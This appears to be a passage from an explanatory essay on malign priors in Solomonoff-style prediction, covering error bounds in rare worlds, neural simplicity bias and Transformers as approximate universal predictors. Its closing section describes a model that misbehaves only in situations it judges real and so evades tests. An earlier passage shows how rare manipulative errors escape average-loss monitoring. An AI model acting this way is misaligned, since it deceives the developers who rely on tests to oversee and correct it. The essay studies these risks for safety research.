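| The Scientist AI Predictor | The chance of a dangerous Predictor is at most C × R | The prior is neutral, and both C and R are small |

The guarantees for a different machine and for a time penalty cover only accuracy, so they don't rule out manipulators who predict well. The guarantees for memory penalties and for agreement address manipulation, but they depend on comparisons between programs that nobody has written. A short list of models is the only option that people can check completely by reading it, provided the models are simple enough.

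### Approximation errors in rare worlds

These proofs mostly describe exact calculations, while real systems learn approximations. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* examines how much of the error bound still holds when a predictor trains on sequences from many worlds, drawn in proportion to their prior weights. Let η be the predictor's extra log loss over a whole sequence relative to the exact mixture of those worlds, averaged over the training distribution. The predictor's extra squared error, averaged over worlds with the same weights, is at most about 0.69 × η. In a single world with prior weight w, however, the extra error can reach a constant multiple of η/w, and the preprint proves that no better general bound is possible.

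The proof constructs a predictor that copies the exact mixture except after one unlikely opening stretch of data. Suppose η is 0.001 bits and the mixture gives that stretch a probability of one in a million. After the stretch, the predictor gives both outcomes a probability of 50% for the next 1,000 observations. This adds at most 1,000 bits of loss when the stretch occurs, so the average loss rises by at most 0.001 bits. In a world that always begins with that stretch, the predictor is useless for those 1,000 observations.

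The preprint doesn't discuss manipulators, but its arithmetic applies to them. A single 10-bit error after the same stretch would raise the average loss by only about 0.00001 bits, which developers who monitor average loss would not notice.

Developers can reduce a predictor's errors in rare situations by training on those situations more often. If they make up a share λ of the training data, the bound on the predictor's average error in them depends on λ, not on how rare they were originally. With λ at 10% and η at 0.001, the extra error is at most a constant times about 3.3. This should help with unusual weather or rare diseases. For an unprecedented decision, however, developers have no real outcomes to train on, and the improved bound is still an average over the whole group of situations.

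A network trained on limited data may give zero probability to something that never appeared in that data, which makes its log loss infinite if that thing happens. The expected gap in log loss between the trained network and the exact mixture can therefore be infinite, even though a large gap becomes very unlikely as the training set grows. Qian Li and Shang-Hua Teng, who wrote the preprint, used AI tools to develop and draft all the proofs, and say they checked and revised them.

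### Measuring a network's preference for simplicity

Researchers can measure a small neural network's prior directly by giving it random parameters many times and counting how often it computes each function. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) did this in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* for a 10-layer network that takes seven bits as input and outputs 0 or 1. The network has 128 possible inputs, so it can compute 2^128, or about 3 × 10^38, different functions.

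They drew 100 million random settings of the parameters. To measure a function's complexity, they wrote its 128 answers as a string and applied a measure based on Lempel-Ziv compression, which shortens strings by finding repeated patterns. With each extra bit of complexity, a function's probability roughly halved while the number of functions roughly doubled, so overall the network was about as likely to produce a complex function as a simple one.

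Mingard and colleagues weakened this preference for simple functions by drawing the initial parameters from a distribution eight times as wide. The simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as probable as the average function, but complex functions were so numerous that the network nearly always produced one.

They then trained both versions on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the rest. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit the training set perfectly, and one picked at random from these does no better than chance on the test. The network with the stronger bias toward simple functions made far fewer errors when the target function was simple, but both versions did badly on very complex targets. Larger networks that classified images of handwritten digits and everyday objects also made more errors when their initial parameters came from a wider distribution.

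The experiment is good evidence that a preference for simple functions helps networks learn. Mingard and colleagues suggest exploring links with Solomonoff induction, but Sterkenburg is sceptical, because Lempel-Ziv compression is only one of many ways to define simplicity.

His objection matters here because manipulators depend on a different kind of simplicity from repeated patterns. A short program can print a million binary digits of π, but Lempel-Ziv compression finds almost no patterns in them. The manipulators' hypothesis is short in the same way, since a few simple rules run for a long time and eventually print complicated data. A preference for repeated patterns gives that hypothesis no advantage. The functions in the experiment are also too small to test the malign prior argument, because writing out a whole function takes only 128 bits, whereas the manipulators in the worked example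 need 1,480.

### How closely sequence models resemble Solomonoff induction

Sequence models, which predict the next symbol from the earlier ones, are closer to Solomonoff's predictor. The best known is the Transformer, the basis of large language models. In an early experiment, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, trained Transformers and other networks on the output of randomly chosen programs. They proved that a network with enough capacity and data would, if training succeeded, converge on a computable version of the universal prior. This version limits the length of each program, the number of steps it may run and the length of its output.

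Nobody can compute the exact universal prior to check how closely a network approximates it. Grau-Moya and colleagues therefore also used simpler sources, in which each symbol depends on a varying number of earlier ones and for which the best possible predictor is known. Their largest Transformers and largest LSTMs (an older kind of network that reads one symbol at a time) matched that predictor on 6,000 sequences of 256 symbols. The LSTMs also performed well on sequences of 1,024 symbols.

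*Transformers As Approximations of Solomonoff Induction* (Young and Witbrock, 2024) proposes that Transformers approximate Solomonoff induction better than any other existing method. The paper reports no measurements of its own but collects evidence for and against this. In principle, neural networks can simulate any Turing machine, and one published design needs only 1,058 neurons. Randomly initialised networks also seem to contain small subnetworks that learn a task well on their own. Training might therefore work somewhat like Bayesian updating, by giving more weight to useful programs that are already present.

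The evidence against the proposal is at least as strong. Real networks store numbers with limited precision, which limits their memory. In other researchers' experiments, Transformers learned tasks that need only a fixed amount of memory much better than tasks that need more. In the 2024 experiment, Transformers were often the best models on sequences no longer than those they had trained on, but often the worst on longer ones. Young and Witbrock think the poor results on longer sequences may be due to how those Transformers recorded each symbol's position. They suggest that a Transformer may be better described as a mixture of simpler machines, such as finite automata.

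That would be encouraging if the automata were small, because a checker could trace all their states. But a network with a million bits of working memory can be in 2^1,000,000 states, far too many to trace. The 2024 training method also doesn't show how a network would treat manipulators, because it stops every program after a fixed number of steps. The training data therefore contain no output from a program that needs more steps to simulate a universe.

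One commenter on Wyeth's post doubts that real systems will reason from a fixed prior. The commenter expects the first superintelligent systems to rely on rough heuristics, as people do, and to formalise their reasoning only after thinking hard about problems such as malign priors. If so, verifying that a system's original prior is non-malign would provide little evidence about the prior it later chose.

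### Models that believe they are being tested

Language models can also form beliefs about whether somebody has staged their situation. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, reported that a model became more likely to judge that it was being tested during an experimental OpenAI training run.

This result shows that a model can believe it is being tested, but not that its prior gives weight to manipulators. Developers do test AI systems, so a model may be right that someone has staged its situation. The testers live in the same world as the model, so believing in them doesn't require believing in a civilisation in a simpler universe.

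The rise still matters for verification. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the situations it takes to be real, but never in those it takes to be tests. Developers will measure a rate of 0.8% if the model recognises a fifth of their tests, and zero if it recognises all of them, however many tests they run.

Researchers could look for manipulators more directly by asking a predictor similar questions with low and high stakes, then checking whether its errors on the high-stakes questions favour a particular side. This could catch manipulators who interfere often, but it would miss any waiting for a single decision more important than anything in the test.
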